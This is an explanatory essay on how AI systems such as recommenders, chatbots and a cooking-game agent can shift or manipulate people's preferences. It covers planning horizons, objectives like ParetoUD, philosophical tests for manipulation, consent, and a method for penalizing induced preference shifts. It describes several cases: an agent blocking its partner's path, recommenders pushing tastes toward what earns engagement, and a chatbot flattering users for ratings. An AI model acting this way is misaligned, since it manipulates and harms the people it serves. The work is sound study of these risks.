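The brackets equal 1 when she does the job and 0 otherwise, and θ runs from 0 to 1. Doing a job makes her like it more. Each onion she delivers moves θ halfway to 1, and each plate moves it halfway to 0. If she starts by caring only about plates, with θ at 0, delivering three onions raises θ to 0.875.

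A soup takes three onions but only one plate, so someone who loves onions can get up to 3 points of enjoyment from it, while someone who loves plates can get 1. Under real-time reward, the agent has a reason to keep a person who loves plates away from them until she switches to onions and learns to like them. Under initial reward, it has a reason to stop her from ever putting an onion in a pot, even when adding one would raise the score, because she might come to like onions. Either agent could do this by standing in her way, as the agent in Hong and colleagues' experiment did to promote tomatoes.

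The agent has little incentive to change her taste, because a finished soup earns 25 points whichever job she prefers. If blocking her made the pair lose one soup, they would lose 26 points, including 1 for the plate she would have enjoyed delivering. They would need 13 later soups at 2 extra points each to make up the loss, so whether the agent blocks her depends on how far ahead it plans.

### How the planning horizon affects influence

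The planning horizon is the number of future steps a system takes into account. A longer horizon allows more kinds of influence. If persuading someone takes 20 conversations, a system trained on episodes of 10 conversations can't learn to do it.

A longer horizon also gives the system more time to make up for reward it loses while influencing someone. Converting Bob takes a single push, but doing so doesn't increase total reward over two steps. Carroll and colleagues prove a general result about longer horizons for a person with two possible reward functions, where the change from one to the other is irreversible and nothing happens by chance. If the system can earn a higher average real-time reward per step after the change than it ever could without it, then every optimal policy will bring about the change when the horizon is long enough. This holds even if the initial loss of reward is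 very large, because it happens only once.

These two effects favour short horizons, but a system with a short horizon can also miss the harm that its influence does later. In an invented version of the clickbait case, a trusting user scores news at 5 and clickbait at 8. After clickbait, she scores news at 1 and clickbait at 0 until a news item restores her trust. A system that looks one step ahead alternates between clickbait and news, for a total of 45 over ten items. A system that looks two steps ahead shows news first, because news followed by clickbait totals 13, while clickbait followed by news totals 9. It repeats this comparison before every item, so it always shows news and reaches a total of 50.

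According to the researchers, YouTube explored longer planning horizons partly to avoid clickbait. But a horizon long enough to reveal the harm of clickbait may also be long enough for the system to learn how to make people addicted. Designers also can't assume that there is a single horizon length at which influence starts or stops being the better policy. In one constructed example, influence scores −10 at each of the first two steps, then 9, then one point less at each later step, while leaving the person alone scores 1 at every step. Influence has the higher total score if the system plans for 6 to 15 steps, but not for fewer or more.

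A system's horizon may also be longer than it looks. In 2016, YouTube chose each video to maximise a prediction of how long the user would keep watching in that session. That prediction depends on everything the user watches afterwards, even though the system picks one video at a time. If engineers keep retraining the prediction on the latest logs, they are in effect running RL over the whole session, and Carroll and colleagues show that, with accurate predictions, this process converges to the policy that RL would find. Real predictions are less accurate, and audiences change, so the convergence may be incomplete. Still, a designer who wants to limit the horizon has to check the time span of the metric as well as the planning method.

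### Requiring every possible self to agree

ParetoUD avoids choosing one version of the person. The letters UD stand for unambiguous desirability, which requires every reachable reward function to rate a policy at least as highly as inaction:

$$EU_\theta(\pi)\geq EU_\theta(\pi_{\mathrm{noop}})\quad\text{for every }\theta\in\Theta$$

EU<sub>θ</sub> is the expected total when R<sub>θ</sub> scores every step. Among the policies that pass, ParetoUD selects a Pareto efficient one, meaning that no other passing policy is better for one reward function without being worse for another. The method never compares the size of one self's scores with another's, so it doesn't have to weigh Bob's −100 against the converted Bob's 100.

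Encouraging either career passes the test for Taylor, but only inaction passes for Bob and Diana. That seems right for Bob, but the rule can also prevent the system from helping him. Suppose the system could show him how conspiracy theories mislead people. Present Bob prefers this to inaction (20 versus 10), but the converted Bob prefers inaction (−100 versus −150). The rule therefore forbids it, even though the converted Bob will never exist unless the system creates him.

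*Constructive Alignment* (2026) builds on this work and argues that robustness alone "collapses alignment into triviality" unless designers also decide how to evaluate changes in preferences. This claim is slightly too strong, since ParetoUD does help Taylor. But the variation on Bob's case supports the paper's call for more structure, because the rule needs a way to decide which possible selves should have a veto.

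ParetoUD also depends on what the designer counts as inaction. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing news as the default, which they call somewhat arbitrary. A designer whose feed already shows clickbait might instead treat that as inaction. The trusting user scores clickbait at 8 and news at 5, so switching to news would fail the test and the clickbait would stay. Constrained real-time reward would also keep the clickbait, because showing news would prevent the disillusionment that now counts as natural.

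A recommender has no obvious way to do nothing, because even an unsorted feed has some order. Studies of social media have used chronological order, random recommendations, other recommenders and no platform as baselines. If the designer chooses the wrong baseline, a cautious objective can protect a harmful status quo.

### How far the negative result goes

Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk causing undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical. One counterexample is enough to show that an objective can't be safe and useful in every setting. But the counterexamples don't show how often the failures would occur, and the researchers used no data from real people. They also did not prove that every other objective would fail. They briefly considered minimising the worst regret across selves and borrowing rules for fair division between people, and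 expected similar problems.

The comparison between Bob and Diana applies more broadly, to any objective that depends only on the mathematical structure. But it relies on a moral judgement about the two cases, and the researchers themselves say that nudging Diana is hard to assess. Privileged reward is a partial exception to the negative result. If the designer chooses a reward function that leads to good behaviour, the researchers see nothing wrong with the objective. But such a function is hard to choose for a system that will face many unforeseen situations.

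The model also assumes that the designer knows every reachable reward function and how each one changes. Nobody knows this about a real person. As the researchers point out, the assumption strengthens their conclusion, because choosing which self's preferences should count remains difficult even with perfect information.

A more important limit is that reward functions in this model score events and can't directly score a change from one reward function to another. Bob can't express that he is happy to change his mind after hearing good evidence but not after a month of recommended videos. He can only give the videos low scores. Alice's first request is also hard to express, because it was about how the assistant should treat her later wishes. Letting people score such changes directly would probably bring the model closer to how they think about their own autonomy, but the designer would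 still have to decide whether and how Alice may revise her rule.

Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because even without a theory of what is optimal, people manage to help friends whose wishes change. They suggest aiming for trade-offs that people find acceptable. For example, the designer and Alice could agree in advance that she can cancel her rule, but that the change takes effect only the next morning. This would give some weight both to her preferences when she set the rule and to her preferences when she wants to cancel it, though it would not establish which are right.

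### What philosophers have said about changing selves

Derek comes from an example in Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit doubted that anyone can evaluate a life from outside time, since every evaluation is made at a particular moment within it. He discussed a present-aim theory, which says a person should act on her current aims, and a self-interest theory, which says she should do what will be best for her in the long run.

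Carroll and colleagues match the present-aim theory to the initial reward objective, possibly with replanning at each step. An assistant that plans once, using Alice's first preferences, refuses to order the fast food, but one that replans from her current preferences whenever she speaks to it places the order. The self-interest theory has no clear counterpart among the eight objectives, because it does not specify which of Alice's changing preferences determine what is best for her in the long run.

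L. A. Paul is more sceptical in *Transformative Experience* (2014). The researchers read her as arguing that people have no rational basis for decisions that change who they are. If becoming a cook will change the standards by which Taylor judges careers, Taylor cannot settle the choice using either the old standards or the new ones. If so, there is no correct objective for the designer of Taylor's assistant to find.

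The researchers attribute the same view to Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018). That is a little misleading, because Callard also defends a rational way to acquire new values. A student may take a music class to learn to love music she can't yet appreciate, and her values change gradually through her own work. This suggests a way to distinguish Diana from Bob that their scores don't reflect. Bob has made no effort to become a conspiracy theorist, but Diana may have hired the trainer because she is trying to become someone who enjoys exercise. If so, the nudges support an effort she has already begun.

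Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) offers a more constructive answer, in which a person gives weights to her past, present and future selves and maximises the weighted average of what they value. Suppose a designer applies this to Bob, with weight *w* on his present reward function and 1 − *w* on the converted one. Always pushing is then worth 100 − 200*w* per step, and doing nothing is worth 110*w* − 100. The system will convert Bob unless his present self gets at least 65% of the weight, so equal weights would not protect him.

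The same threshold applies to Diana, so the designer has to choose different weights for the two cases, and the theory does not say what those weights should be. Carroll and colleagues consider Pettigrew's framework a significant step forward but add that reassessing the weights at each decision could make plans inconsistent. An assistant raises a further difficulty. If Bob supplies the weights himself, a system that can change his preferences may also be able to change the weights. (Pettigrew's later test for nudges, which asks for approval both before and after, is close to unambiguous desirability.)

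All eight objectives add up scores over time, which some philosophers reject. James Griffin criticised this "totting-up" view of well-being in 1986, and others argue that the story of a life matters as well as the sum of its moments. A designer who agrees with them could score Derek's whole course of life instead of adding up its steps. This is mathematically possible, but someone would still have to decide which of Derek's changing preferences to base the score on.

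### Later work on preferences that move

*AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026), a survey, reviews research that treats alignment as a continuing process rather than a target fixed during training. In one framework it describes, a system's success depends on how satisfied people are over a course of events, not with single outputs. The survey finds a shared intuition in this research that systems should respond to gradual changes in norms and expectations. That would help with the lock-in that initial reward causes. But a system that only adapts to Bob's changing preferences will show him conspiracy theories once he has been converted, even if the system converted him.

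*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) deals with a similar problem in people's moral judgements, which shifted between sessions. It distinguishes legitimate changes, which a system should follow, from illegitimate ones, which it might ignore. Some participants used fewer features of the cases in later sessions. They may have worked out what mattered to them, which would make their later answers the better guide, or they may have stopped considering all the information, in which case a designer should perhaps disregard the change. A record of the answers does not show which happened.

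To learn more about how the change happened, a researcher could test whether participants still notice the features they no longer use, or show them their earlier and later answers side by side and ask which they stand by and why. If the participants had been using an AI system between sessions, their answers might reflect its influence too, so the researcher would also need to follow similar people who had not used it.

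## Telling help from manipulation

A cook may stop using onions because her partner explains the tomato bonus, or because her partner keeps blocking them. Even if both games end with the same score, most people would think better of the partner who explained, because they care about how the cook was influenced as well as the result.

Manipulation usually means objectionable influence that stops short of force, but philosophers have not agreed on a definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), revised in 2026, describes Irving, who wants to change Tonya's plans and has run out of good reasons. He might charm her, exaggerate, nag, make her feel guilty or make her doubt her own judgement. People could reasonably call any of these tactics manipulation, though they have little else in common. Some theorists hold that manipulation bypasses a person's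 reason, while others consider it a kind of trickery or a kind of pressure.

Someone judging an AI system could take six tests from this literature and from the related debate about nudges:

- Endorsement: the person would approve of the result.
- Openness: she can see how the system is influencing her.
- Reasoning: the influence works through her own thinking.
- Options: she can still choose otherwise.
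- Harm: the influence does not leave her worse off.
- Reward: the system's training did not reward it for what she does, thinks or feels.

### Better off, as judged by themselves

A nudge arranges a choice to steer people without removing any option. In *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein wrote that nudges should "make choosers better off, as judged by themselves". Sunstein's *'Better Off, As Judged By Themselves'* (2017) explains this standard with several invented people. One of them, Luke, has heart disease and wants to take his medicines but sometimes forgets, so his doctor sends him text reminders, which he is glad to get. This is a very clear case of help because what he wanted beforehand agrees with what he thinks afterwards.

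Thomas is a harder case. He is seriously ill and can't decide whether to have an operation. His doctor advises him to have it and stresses what he could lose by refusing, so he agrees. If the doctor had advised against it and stressed what he could lose by going ahead, he would have refused. He would think he had chosen well either way, so asking him afterwards can't show which advice was better for him.

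The economist Robert Sugden doubts that Thomas's approval would last. In his reply to Sunstein, *'Better off, as judged by themselves'*, Sugden (2017) imagines Thomas reading a medical website with the opposite emphasis shortly before surgery and wishing he had refused. Thomas's judgement depends on the context in which he makes it, so the doctor can't use that judgement to decide which context to put him in.

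One way round this is to ask what Thomas would choose with full information and no bias. Economists call this preference purification. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that it treats a human being as a rational agent with settled preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell that makes mistakes. Economists assume that this inner agent is rational, but nobody has explained its psychology.

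Infante and colleagues' best example is an experiment with coffee mugs. Students who could choose between a mug and some money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Others, who had just received the mug and could sell it back, valued it at $7.12. Both groups would leave with either a mug or money, so the difference looks irrational. But the experiment doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low, and an economist who wants to correct the mistake has to decide which. They accept that some mistakes are plain, such as paying more than necessary for identical electricity.

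Sunstein's article responds to an earlier version of this objection. He concedes that people's own judgements don't settle cases like Thomas's, and suggests studying their welfare directly or finding out what informed people pick when they have to make an active choice. But he thinks many people, like Luke, have clear goals and fail to meet them. He adds that the standard still excludes some nudges, such as an employer moving the salads to the front of the cafeteria when the staff dislike them. Sunstein also accepts that nudges are paternalistic, but only about means. He compares a nudge to a satellite navigation device, which picks the route and leaves the destination to the driver.

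*The Econ within or the Econ above* offers another defence of preference purification, based on structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together. This defence does not need an inner agent who reasons perfectly, so it answers the complaint about psychology. But consistency alone would not settle how much the mug is worth to a student, who could become consistent at either price.

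Sunstein and Sugden also disagree about how many people want help with self-control. When Sunstein asked about 200 people online whether they had any self-control problem, large or small, 70% said yes. Sugden replies that even a trivial problem would count, and that the question began "Many people believe", which is itself a nudge. He would rather count how many people use tools that restrain them. At one British betting firm with 2.7 million online users, gamblers used a "panic button" to lock about 3,000 accounts a week. That is one account in 900 each week, but most of the other users may have had no need to restrain themselves, so this figure doesn't show how many people want help either.

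Thomas is the more worrying example for a trained system. A system that learns from records can compare many ways of framing its advice and keep the one that earns the most reward. If people are content under every framing, their contentment isn't evidence that the system chose well for them. A person's endorsement is stronger evidence when they asked for the help in advance, still approve later, and have heard about the matter from someone other than the system.

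### Influence that people cannot see

The openness test comes from an influential theory by Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, who define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that people are not consciously aware of and could not easily notice. The theory is appealing because people can't resist or object to influence they can't detect.

However, people count nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips as manipulation even though they are easy to notice. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, conclude that covertness is a good proxy for manipulation but fails in cases like these. An action can also be visible while its purpose is hidden. For example, the cook sees the plate beside her but doesn't know that her partner earns more if she serves the soup.

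The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports Alan Strudler's narrower idea that influence is manipulative if it works only because the person is unaware of how it works. A judge can therefore ask whether the influence would still work if someone explained it to the person. If the agent could tell its partner that it had left the plate so that she could serve the soup, the plate would probably work even better. A chatbot that admitted to praising an essay because praise brings good ratings would probably get worse ones. Failing this test suggests manipulation, but passing it doesn't rule manipulation out, since a guilt trip can work on someone who knows exactly what is happening.

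### Influence through good reasons

People usually describe respectful influence as giving someone reasons, and contrast it with bypassing her reason. Taken literally, bypassing reason covers very little. Subliminal messages would do it if they worked as people imagine, but none of Irving's tactics does so completely, because Tonya still thinks about what to do. The test is more useful if it also covers influence that exploits flaws in reasoning.

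*Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (Gorin, 2014) describes a doctor who does not want to spend scarce resources on treating a woman of ninety, whom he expects to live no more than six months. She has insisted on the treatment. He tells her that 10% of patients do not survive it, rather than that 90% do, and she decides it is too risky. His statement is true, but he has used a known quirk of human judgement to turn her against what she wanted.

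The same quirk can also help people. Gorin describes a severely depressed patient whose illness makes it difficult for her to make the decision she would endorse on reflection. Her doctor leads her to that decision by framing the figures in a way that bypasses her reasoning at that moment.

Gorin's most striking example, by contrast, involves influence through argument alone. Jacques believes in God and is convinced that without God his life would not be worth living. His cousin James, who stands to inherit his money, presents the strongest arguments he can find against God's existence, intending that Jacques will kill himself. Jacques reasons carefully from beliefs he already held, accepts the arguments and kills himself. Gorin concludes that a person can manipulate somebody by giving her nothing but good reasons. One could reply that James is wicked without being manipulative, but either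 way his conduct passes the reasoning test.

A chatbot can use true and relevant arguments to serve a goal its user would reject. Hackenburg and colleagues attributed much of their AI persuaders' advantage to the amount of information the persuaders supplied. A judge who checked only whether a chatbot gave arguments for its position would overlook which position it chose to argue for and any false claims it made.

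### Freedom to choose otherwise, and harm

Thaler and Sunstein defend nudges partly because people can refuse them. In another of Sunstein's examples, a university enrols a professor in its pension plan automatically, and she can leave whenever she likes. The option to leave protects people whose goals the designer has misjudged.

But Irving also leaves all of Tonya's options open, and so does a flatterer. An option can also remain available but become a nuisance to use. Sunstein calls deliberate obstacles of this kind "sludge". Removing options is not always wrong either, since the gamblers who pressed the panic button wanted the firm to lock them out.

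Harm seems closer to what a judge should care about, and a system that leaves people poorer or sicker is hard to justify. But honest advice can turn out badly, and the depressed patient benefited from a trick. Harm can also be too small to notice each time it happens. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) gives the example of someone who stays on a platform when she doesn't want to and misses the chance to do her laundry. Repeated often enough, this can add up to years of scrolling, yet an auditor who examined single sessions might find nothing wrong.

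### Incentives and intent in a trained policy

Some defenders of nudges point out that framing is unavoidable, since a cafeteria manager has to put something at eye level. Likewise, a recommender has to show videos in some order. The Stanford Encyclopedia answers with a story about Jones, who is travelling to a job interview on a train so crowded that he can't help bumping into people. He uses the crush to knock a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. Jones couldn't avoid bumping into people, but that doesn't excuse him for knocking his rival off the train on purpose.

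It would help to know whether a trained system intends its influence in anything like this sense. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) analyse manipulation in terms of incentives, intent, covertness and harm. They call a system manipulative if it acts as though it were pursuing an incentive to change someone, intentionally and covertly. Their definition does not require harm, so well-meant trickery counts.

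A system has an incentive to change people if doing so would raise its reward. Franklin and colleagues mention recommenders, which may do better if their users become more predictable. A designer can look for such incentives before training begins. But a system may have an incentive and not find a way to act on it, and it can also change people by accident.

The criterion of intent is meant to separate influence that a system pursues from influence that happens by accident. Carroll, Chan and colleagues say a system intends a behaviour if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. This is hard to apply to model-free RL, in which a system learns the values of actions without learning to predict what will happen next. The kitchen agent, which learned this way, puts a plate down because its network has given that move a high value, and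 the network need not represent the partner picking the plate up. The nearest thing to planning happened during training, when the value of the soup was passed back to the earlier move of putting the plate down. If intent requires a plan inside the network, we may find none, but if any tendency to raise the reward counts, we will find intent in every trained system.

The words "as though" let a judge look at behaviour instead, and ask whether the system's actions depend on their effect on the person. In the kitchen, the agent stopped blocking the onions once its partner seemed to be going for the tomatoes. An agent that just happened to be in the way would have had no reason to move then, so this is fairly good evidence that the blocking was directed at her. To test the plate case, a designer could train a second agent on the same records without the bonus for soups the partner serves. If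 the second agent leaves far fewer plates beside her, the first learned to leave them there largely because of what she would do with them.

Neither check shows that the agent wanted anything. That would be a problem under the theory that manipulation is trickery, which *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes as the most influential. On that theory, a manipulator tries to make someone violate what the manipulator believes are the norms for beliefs, desires or emotions. The kitchen agent presumably has no beliefs about norms, so it could not manipulate anyone, whatever it did. The behavioural definition is more useful for judging systems like this one.

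The question also matters legally because the European Union's AI Act refers to "purposefully" manipulative techniques. *Manipulation and the AI Act* considers attributing the designer's intention to the system, or asking whether the harm was foreseeable, as courts do in negligence cases. The designer's intention is easy to establish in the kitchen experiments, where the researchers built tasks that called for influence. It is less useful for judging a chatbot that learned to flatter users when its designers wanted to satisfy them. Foreseeability suits that case better, since experiments with user feedback have already shown what can go wrong.

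### Four cases

The table applies the tests to the plate, the blocked onions, and two cases outside the kitchen. The first is Luke's reminder, now assuming that an app learns when to send it from whether he takes his medicine. In the second, a chatbot praises a weak business plan, and the pleased user gives the answer a thumbs-up, which is later used as reward.

| Test | Plate within reach | Blocked onions | Requested reminder | Flattery for a rating |
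|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsement | Probably passes | Unclear | Passes | Passes that day, may fail later |
| Openness | Passes, though the purpose is unstated | Passes, though the purpose is unstated | Passes | Fails |
| Reasoning | Mostly passes | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Options | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Harm | Passes | Unclear | Passes | Fails if she acts on the praise |
| Reward | Fails | Passes | Fails | Fails |

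Some of these verdicts depend on facts that nobody recorded. Blocking probably does little harm if the cook only wants points, but if she likes onions, she loses something she cares about. The plate mostly passes the reasoning test because it makes the soup easier to serve, which is a real reason to serve it, although she may also pick up the plate out of habit.

The openness and options tests give different results for the two worst cases. The blocking is done openly, so it passes the openness test, which counts only hidden influence as manipulation. Flattery passes the options test, which considers only freedom of choice, because the user can ignore the praise.

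The reward test gives the oddest results. The bonus in the plate game depended directly on what the partner did, while the tomato bonus did not. The test therefore clears the blocking but flags the plate and the reminder Luke asked for. If the test covered any reward that a system could raise by changing someone's behaviour, it would flag all four cases. Such an incentive is a good reason to look closely at a system, but it doesn't settle whether the system is manipulating someone.

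A judge also needs a rule for combining the tests. Cardiff University's *Unravelling the Complexity of Manipulation Theories* describes "laundry list" theories, on which influence is manipulative if it has some or all of a list of features. A rule that counted influence as manipulative for failing any one test would include Luke's reminder, and a rule that required it to fail every test would leave out the flattery. Requiring influence to pass both the openness and options tests would sort these four cases as most people probably would, allowing the plate and the reminder but not the blocking or the flattery. But that rule would also allow a guilt trip, which is obvious to its target and leaves her free to refuse. Adding the reasoning test would exclude the guilt trip, but it would also exclude the doctor who helped the depressed patient.

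### Consent to kinds of influence

Micah Carroll told Science News that blocking a fellow cook's path could count as a form of coercion, even if the AI is trying to help. The paper he wrote with Chan and colleagues distinguishes persuasion from coercion by whether the person assents, and a cook whose way to the onions is blocked has to go elsewhere whether or not she agrees. People differ in which types of influence they accept, so one solution is to ask them. Someone might be happy for an AI to argue for a strategy but not to force it on her. Carroll also told Science News that the field has yet to give people a way to tell a system which types they accept.

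Luke consented in a simple way by asking for reminders about his medicine, but he did not say whether the app may send ten a day, mention his grandchildren, warn him about heart attacks or message his wife when he ignores it. To cover these, his consent would have to specify the goal, the acceptable means, the personal information the app may use and how insistent it may be. It would also need an end date and an easy way to withdraw. If the app might change what he wants as well as what he does, he should have a say in that too.

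Acceptable means are especially hard to specify in offline RL, because its appeal is that it can find strategies nobody in the records used. If Luke listed the means he allows, the app could use nothing new. If he listed only what he forbids, the app might find something just as bad that he hadn't thought of. Suppose a cook forbids her partner, an agent that gets more reward for tomato soup, to stand in her way. The agent could carry the onions to the far end of the kitchen instead. This would obey her rule but have much the same effect.

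She would do better to describe the effect, by requiring that the onions stay as easy to reach as they would be without the agent's interference. A rule like this can cover strategies that no one has discovered yet, as long as somebody can check each new strategy against it. Checking is simple when the rule is about distances in a grid, but much harder for a rule such as "don't play on my fears", because people will disagree about which messages do that.

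General consent is therefore reasonable for methods similar to those the person had in mind, and for effects that someone can measure. When a system finds a different kind of method, the designer should describe it to the person and ask again before using it. The system should not write that request if its reward depends on the answer. Medical ethicists widely hold that manipulation undermines consent, and a system trained to obtain permission could learn to get it through manipulation, such as flattery.

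### What a system knows about the person

A system that knows someone well can follow their wishes more closely, but it can also find their weak points. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues for systems that learn what each user wants instead of serving an average user. She also acknowledges that a system could use a model of someone's values, biases and emotional vulnerabilities to write messages designed to overcome their resistance. If Luke's app learns that he is tired and distracted after nine in the evening, it can remind him earlier. A shop with the same information could wait until then to offer him something he doesn't need.

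She warns in particular of "preference laundering", in which a system gradually leads people to want what suits its objectives and then appears to serve their wishes. As with Alice and the fast food, asking people afterwards would not reveal it.

Gârbacea nevertheless rejects the idea that systems should avoid learning about individuals. She argues that a system built for the average user also manipulates people, by pushing everyone towards the majority's preferences. The comparison has some force, but a system that treats everyone alike can't single out the few users who respond to harmful encouragement, the way the chatbot trained on user feedback did.

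She proposes limiting what a system may adapt. It could freely match a user's preferred tone, format and level of detail. Sensitive or value-laden topics would need safeguards such as transparency and user control, and factual accuracy would be the same for everyone. Under that rule, the chatbot could give its verdict on the business plan as gently as the user liked, but it could not say that the plan was good.

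She would also let people view, correct and delete what a system has learned about them. Luke could see that his app lists him as distracted in the evenings, and remove the entry. But he could not tell from the entry which messages the app had timed or worded because of it, so he would also need a record of those choices.

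## Measuring and limiting unwanted changes in people before deployment

Records of an app's messages can help a user only after the messages have influenced him. Before releasing a new policy, a designer would like to know how it will change what people want. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a method that needs only records of what people saw and picked. The designer trains a model of users on these records, simulates how their preferences would change under the new policy, and compares the result with changes that seem safe. She then penalises the difference when training the recommender.

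### Simulating preferences under a new recommender

The method represents a person's preferences at step *t* as a list of numbers, *u*<sub>t</sub>. Each item has a matching list, *x*, that describes its features. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results gives the item's value to the person, *x*<sup>⊤</sup>*u*<sub>t</sub>. If the person's preferences are 0.8 for comedy and 0.6 for politics, a pure comedy clip has a value of 0.8.

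At each step, the recommender shows her a selection of items, *s*, and she picks one. The records contain the selections and the picks but not her preferences, so the designer has to assume how preferences lead to picks. Carroll and colleagues used a standard rule called the conditional logit model:

$$P(x\mid s,u)\propto P(s=x)\,e^{\beta x^{\top}u}$$

The first factor is that kind of item's share of the selection. The number β sets how consistently she picks what she values.

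A neural network takes a user's history of selections shown and picks made, and produces a probability distribution over the user's next preferences. A choice rule turns this into a prediction of the next pick, and training adjusts the network until its predictions fit the recorded picks. To simulate a new recommender, the designer has it choose a selection, draws a pick from the model's prediction, and adds both to the history. The designer repeats this for each later step. Averaging many runs gives an estimate of what people would prefer at each step.

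The old recommender may already have changed the preferences of people in the records, and a simulation that starts from their present preferences would miss this. The researchers therefore trained a second network to estimate people's original preferences from their later picks, and a third to simulate how those preferences would have developed under a different recommender.

### Safe shifts and the penalty

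Carroll and colleagues named two kinds of change they were willing to trust, called safe shifts, instead of trying to list every bad change. They treated anything far from the safe shifts as a reason to investigate. One safe shift is no change, and the other is the change that would have happened if the recommender had shown items at random, which they call a natural preference shift. Ideally, they would have used the preferences of someone who could see and consider all the available content. Random selections are a rough substitute, but they remove the recommender's influence over what people see.

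The distance between the preferences that a policy π induces and the safe ones is

$$D(u^{\pi},u^{\text{safe}})=\sum_t\mathbb{E}\left[x_t^{\top}u_t^{\pi}-x_t^{\top}u_t^{\text{safe}}\right]$$

The formula scores the items a user picked under both her induced preferences and the safe ones, then adds up the differences to get the distance. Suppose the user picks ten items that each score 0.9 under her induced preferences and 0.5 under the safe ones. Engagement, the total score under her induced preferences, is 9, and the distance is 4. A second policy has an engagement of 5.5 and a distance of 0. If the designer subtracts ν times the distance from engagement, the first policy scores 9 − 4ν and the second scores 5.5, so the second scores higher once ν exceeds 0.875. The designer can't determine ν from the records, because it expresses how much engagement the designer would give up to avoid a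 change in people.

The full objective subtracts a penalty for each kind of safe shift:

$$\sum_t\mathbb{E}\left[x_t^{\top}u_t^{\pi}\right]-\nu_1D(u^{\pi},u_0)-\nu_2D(u^{\pi},u^{\text{rnd}})$$

Here *u*<sub>0</sub> stands for her original preferences and *u*<sup>rnd</sup> for those she would have had with random recommendations. If both weights are 1/3, this is the average of three scores for the same picks, one under each set of preferences. Carroll and colleagues weighted the three scores equally in their experiments.

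*D* covers only the items a person picks, so despite its name it does not measure how far her preferences have moved overall. If she came to hate opera and the recommender never showed her any, *D* would not change. *D* can also be negative, as happened in the experiments.

### Results with simulated users

All the users in these experiments were simulated. Their preferences were points on a circle, starting near 130 degrees, and tended to move towards whatever the feed led users to expect. Users with preferences around 270 degrees more consistently picked what they valued, so a recommender could earn more engagement by moving users there. The researchers built in this incentive deliberately and caution that real settings may not contain it.

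They first used oracle training, in which the recommender learns by interacting directly with the simulated users. The table compares RL, which plans ahead, with a myopic recommender, which considers only the next pick. The combined score is the sum of the other three, apart from rounding.

| Score for the items people picked | Myopic, no penalty | RL, no penalty | Myopic, with penalty | RL, with penalty |
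|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under current preferences (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Under original preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Under natural preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Combined | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, RL earned the most engagement by shifting people's tastes toward ones under which its items scored well. Under people's original preferences, those items had slightly negative value. The myopic recommender shifted people's tastes in the same direction, but less strongly. Recommenders with short planning horizons therefore also need to be checked, especially since Carroll and colleagues noted in their 2024 work on changing rewards that most recommenders then in use were myopic.

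The penalty raised RL's combined score from 6.33 to 16.05 and reduced its engagement from 7.49 to 5.28. The researchers call this loss slight, but it is about 30%, which few companies would accept easily. The penalised policy was also trained on the combined score used to evaluate it, so the higher score shows that the penalty steered training as intended. Whether people were better off depends on whether the safe shifts were the right standard.

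The last column shows a problem with that standard. People's picks scored 6.21 under their original preferences but only 5.28 under their current ones, so the distance from the original preferences was −0.93. The formula therefore rewarded the policy for serving tastes that people had partly left behind.

A real designer usually could not train on people this freely, so the researchers repeated the experiment inside the simulator they had learned from records. They scored the resulting policies using the simulated users' true preferences. With the penalty, engagement fell from 6.40 to 5.48 and the combined score rose from 3.36 to 15.52.

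Using the learned model alone, the estimated scores for the same two policies were 7.17 and 15.15. The model ranked the policies correctly but gave the unpenalised one more than twice its true score. Most of the error came from its estimate of how that policy's items scored under natural preferences, which was 1.48 when the true value was −1.83. With these estimates, a designer who set a pass mark of 5 for the combined score would have approved both policies.

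### What a wrong choice rule does

As with the cook who always takes onions, the same picks can come from different preferences. Suppose someone sees equal numbers of cooking and politics videos, and she picks cooking 75% of the time at first and 90% later. If β has stayed the same, the gap between how much she values the two has doubled. If β has doubled, perhaps because she now picks out of habit, the gap has not changed.

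Carroll and colleagues found that a moderately wrong rule still gave estimates close to the best possible ones, though larger errors made the estimates worse. Wrong rules also tended to predict picks less accurately, so a designer can compare several rules and keep the one that predicts best. This comparison cannot distinguish between rules that predict the same picks.

Experiments can at least test how recommendations affect choices. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) describes one at Netflix with eight groups of about a million users each. For five weeks, each group saw more titles from one category, such as unscripted shows, in place of some others. The researchers used the results to check whether their choice model had correctly identified the effect of recommendations. Such an experiment shows what people choose when a title is easier to find, not whether they have come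 to like it more.

Even a correct choice rule recovers only what someone wants when choosing. *Constructive Alignment* distinguishes these short-term wants from practical goals, commitments to being a certain kind of person, and abstract values. A feed could change what someone watches in the evening without affecting her values, or it could weaken a commitment that her choices never revealed.

### Records and simulators

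The simulated records were unusually helpful. They contained 10,000 histories of ten picks each. In half of them, the recommender chose at random among selections that each concentrated on one kind of content. In the other half, it showed an even mix of everything 80% of the time. The random recommender used as the baseline shows this same even mix, so the network had plenty of data about the baseline. A platform that has always promoted whatever people click would lack such records unless it showed varied selections to some users for a while, which would reduce engagement somewhat.

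Leaving preference change out of the model also has risks. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (2024) considers a recommender that never suggests harmful content, although people can find it elsewhere. For this recommender, the best recommendations differ drastically depending on whether the model allows preferences to change.

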